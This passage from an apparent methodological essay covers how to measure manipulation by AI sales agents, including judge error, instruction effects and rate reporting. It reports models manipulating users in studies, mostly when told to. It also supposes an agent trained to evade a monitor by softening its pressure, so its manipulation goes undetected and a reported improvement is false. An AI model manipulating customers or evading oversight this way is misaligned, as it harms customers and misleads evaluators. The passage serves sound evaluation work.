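Even so, these figures can't go straight into the correction. The judge checks each response for eight cues, so it has eight chances to raise a false flag. At 95% specificity per cue, and if errors are independent, it would flag about 34% of responses that contained no cue. That is more than the 30.3% it flagged when the researchers told the model to manipulate, so the corrected rate would be below zero. The judge must therefore raise false flags less often on real conversations than on the validation set.

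A separate set of simulated conversations supports this. When the researchers told the model only to help a simulated user reach a decision, the judge flagged 1.9% of the model's responses. The judge's false-flag rate on ordinary helpful responses therefore can't be much higher than 1.9%, though it could be higher on persuasive responses, which look more like the cues.

On the harder test described earlier, people rejected about 30% of the judge's flags. If they rejected the same share in the main experiment, the rate would fall from 30.3% to about 21% for the model told to use the cues, and from 8.8% to about 6% for the model with only a hidden goal. The first rate would still be more than three times the second. Ignoring missed cues, about 70% of the first model's flags would have to be wrong for the rates to be equal, even if every flag for the second model were correct. A stricter judge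 would therefore rank the two models the same way, but the rates themselves could change by a third or more.

The labels the judge should have matched are harder to determine. On a small number of difficult responses, experts agreed with the judge at an alpha of 0.15 and with ordinary raters at an alpha of −0.046. Both scores are close to chance, so borderline cases had no agreed label to use for a correction.

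The codebook also defines false urgency broadly, as pressuring someone by emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity. The claim doesn't have to be false, so Pitch A could count even though the sale really ends on Sunday. A judge that checked each deadline and excluded the real ones would report a lower rate for this cue. The effect on the published totals is probably small, because the most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on other people or groups, and appeals to guilt. The effect could be large in a shop, where deadlines are routine.

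### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Capability is whether an agent can manipulate at all, and testers usually measure it by telling the agent to try. One conversation that careful readers accept as manipulative is enough to show capability. The judge's error rate matters little here because people can check the conversations it flags. A low rate of manipulation doesn't show that an agent lacks the capability, since the agent may have refused the instruction or the tester may have written a poor prompt.

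How often a model manipulates depends on the exact conditions. In *ChatbotManip*, raters called 84% of conversations manipulative when the prompt named a tactic, and the DeepMind study's figure was 30.3%. Both figures mostly show what models do when someone asks them to manipulate. They help in judging how easily a dishonest shop could misuse a model, but are little help in estimating how often a model would manipulate customers for an honest shop that only wants to sell mattresses.

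Even the conditions without such an instruction involve some prompting. The researchers gave the DeepMind model behind the 8.8% figure a hidden goal and a side to argue for, but also told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. An agent with an openly stated sales target might behave differently.

The 75% might partly reflect chatbots following an instruction to manipulate. The prompt template published in *ChatbotManip* introduces each tactic with the words "Use this type of manipulation". The paper says the researchers filled in this template for every kind of conversation, including the persuasive and helpful ones, and doesn't mention changing the wording. If they left those words in, the chatbots supposedly told only to persuade were also told to use a type of manipulation.

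Of the three tests, El and Zou's comes closest to measuring unprompted behaviour in sales. They told their models to encourage customers to buy while staying true to the product description, so any false claims went against the instructions. But the models wrote single pitches and never had to answer a customer's doubts.

How often a model manipulates also depends on how the customer behaves. In the DeepMind study, the judge flagged 64.5% of responses to simulated users when the model had instructions to manipulate and 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal. Both rates were more than double those with real people. The researchers think simulated users behaved differently from real ones. The researchers were also free to prompt the model more aggressively when no real person was involved. A rate measured on simulated mattress customers may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for real ones.

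### Rankings, changes and absolute rates

A tester can show that one agent manipulates more than another without knowing the exact rate for either. Both agents must face the same customers, products and instructions, and the tester must count the same unit for both. The judge's errors must also be about equal for both agents, or too small to explain the gap. In the earlier example, a ten-point difference in specificity created the whole gap between 17% and 26%. The same difference would explain only a small part of a gap between 17% and 60%.

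Rankings can also depend on the definition of manipulation. An agent that never lies but often uses customers' private troubles would rank above a liar under judge 1's definition, but could rank below one under judge 2's. If the order changes, a tester should publish both rankings instead of choosing one.

A before-and-after comparison avoids some of these problems because the agent, the shop and the customers can stay the same. The tester should also keep the same judge and prompt, or have the new judge relabel the old transcripts. The main danger is that the change to the agent also changed how easily the judge can detect its manipulation. Suppose a developer trains an agent to avoid flags, and the agent learns to phrase its pressure more gently. If it still manipulates in 10% of dialogues but the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40, the reported rate falls from 17% to 13%. The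 developer could wrongly report this as an improvement. People need to read a sample of unflagged dialogues from after the change to rule this out.

An absolute rate of manipulation is the hardest claim to justify. It requires a stated definition of manipulation, human labels on a random sample of the agent's own dialogues, and an uncertainty interval that includes judge error. It also requires a description of the test conditions, because a rate from a test in which every customer mentions a divorce doesn't apply to a shop where few customers do.

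Showing that manipulation is very rare takes a large sample. If people read 300 random dialogues and find no manipulation, the true rate is probably below 1%, provided they would have recognised it. The audit of the sales agent Javo used a ceiling of 0.1% of turns. A judge would need a specificity above 99.9% to keep false flags alone under that ceiling. To confirm that specificity, people would have to check about 3,000 acceptable turns and find no false flags.

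The mattress shop might defensibly claim, "We told the agent to sell but not how, and tested it on 1,200 simulated customers. It manipulated about 11% of them (95% interval 7% to 15%). We counted knowingly false claims and appeals to private troubles as manipulation, but not pressure over true deadlines. Two people labelled 200 of the conversations, and a model judge labelled all 1,200." The shop should also report how often the two people disagreed, and what the rate would be if it counted every conversation that either of them called manipulative.
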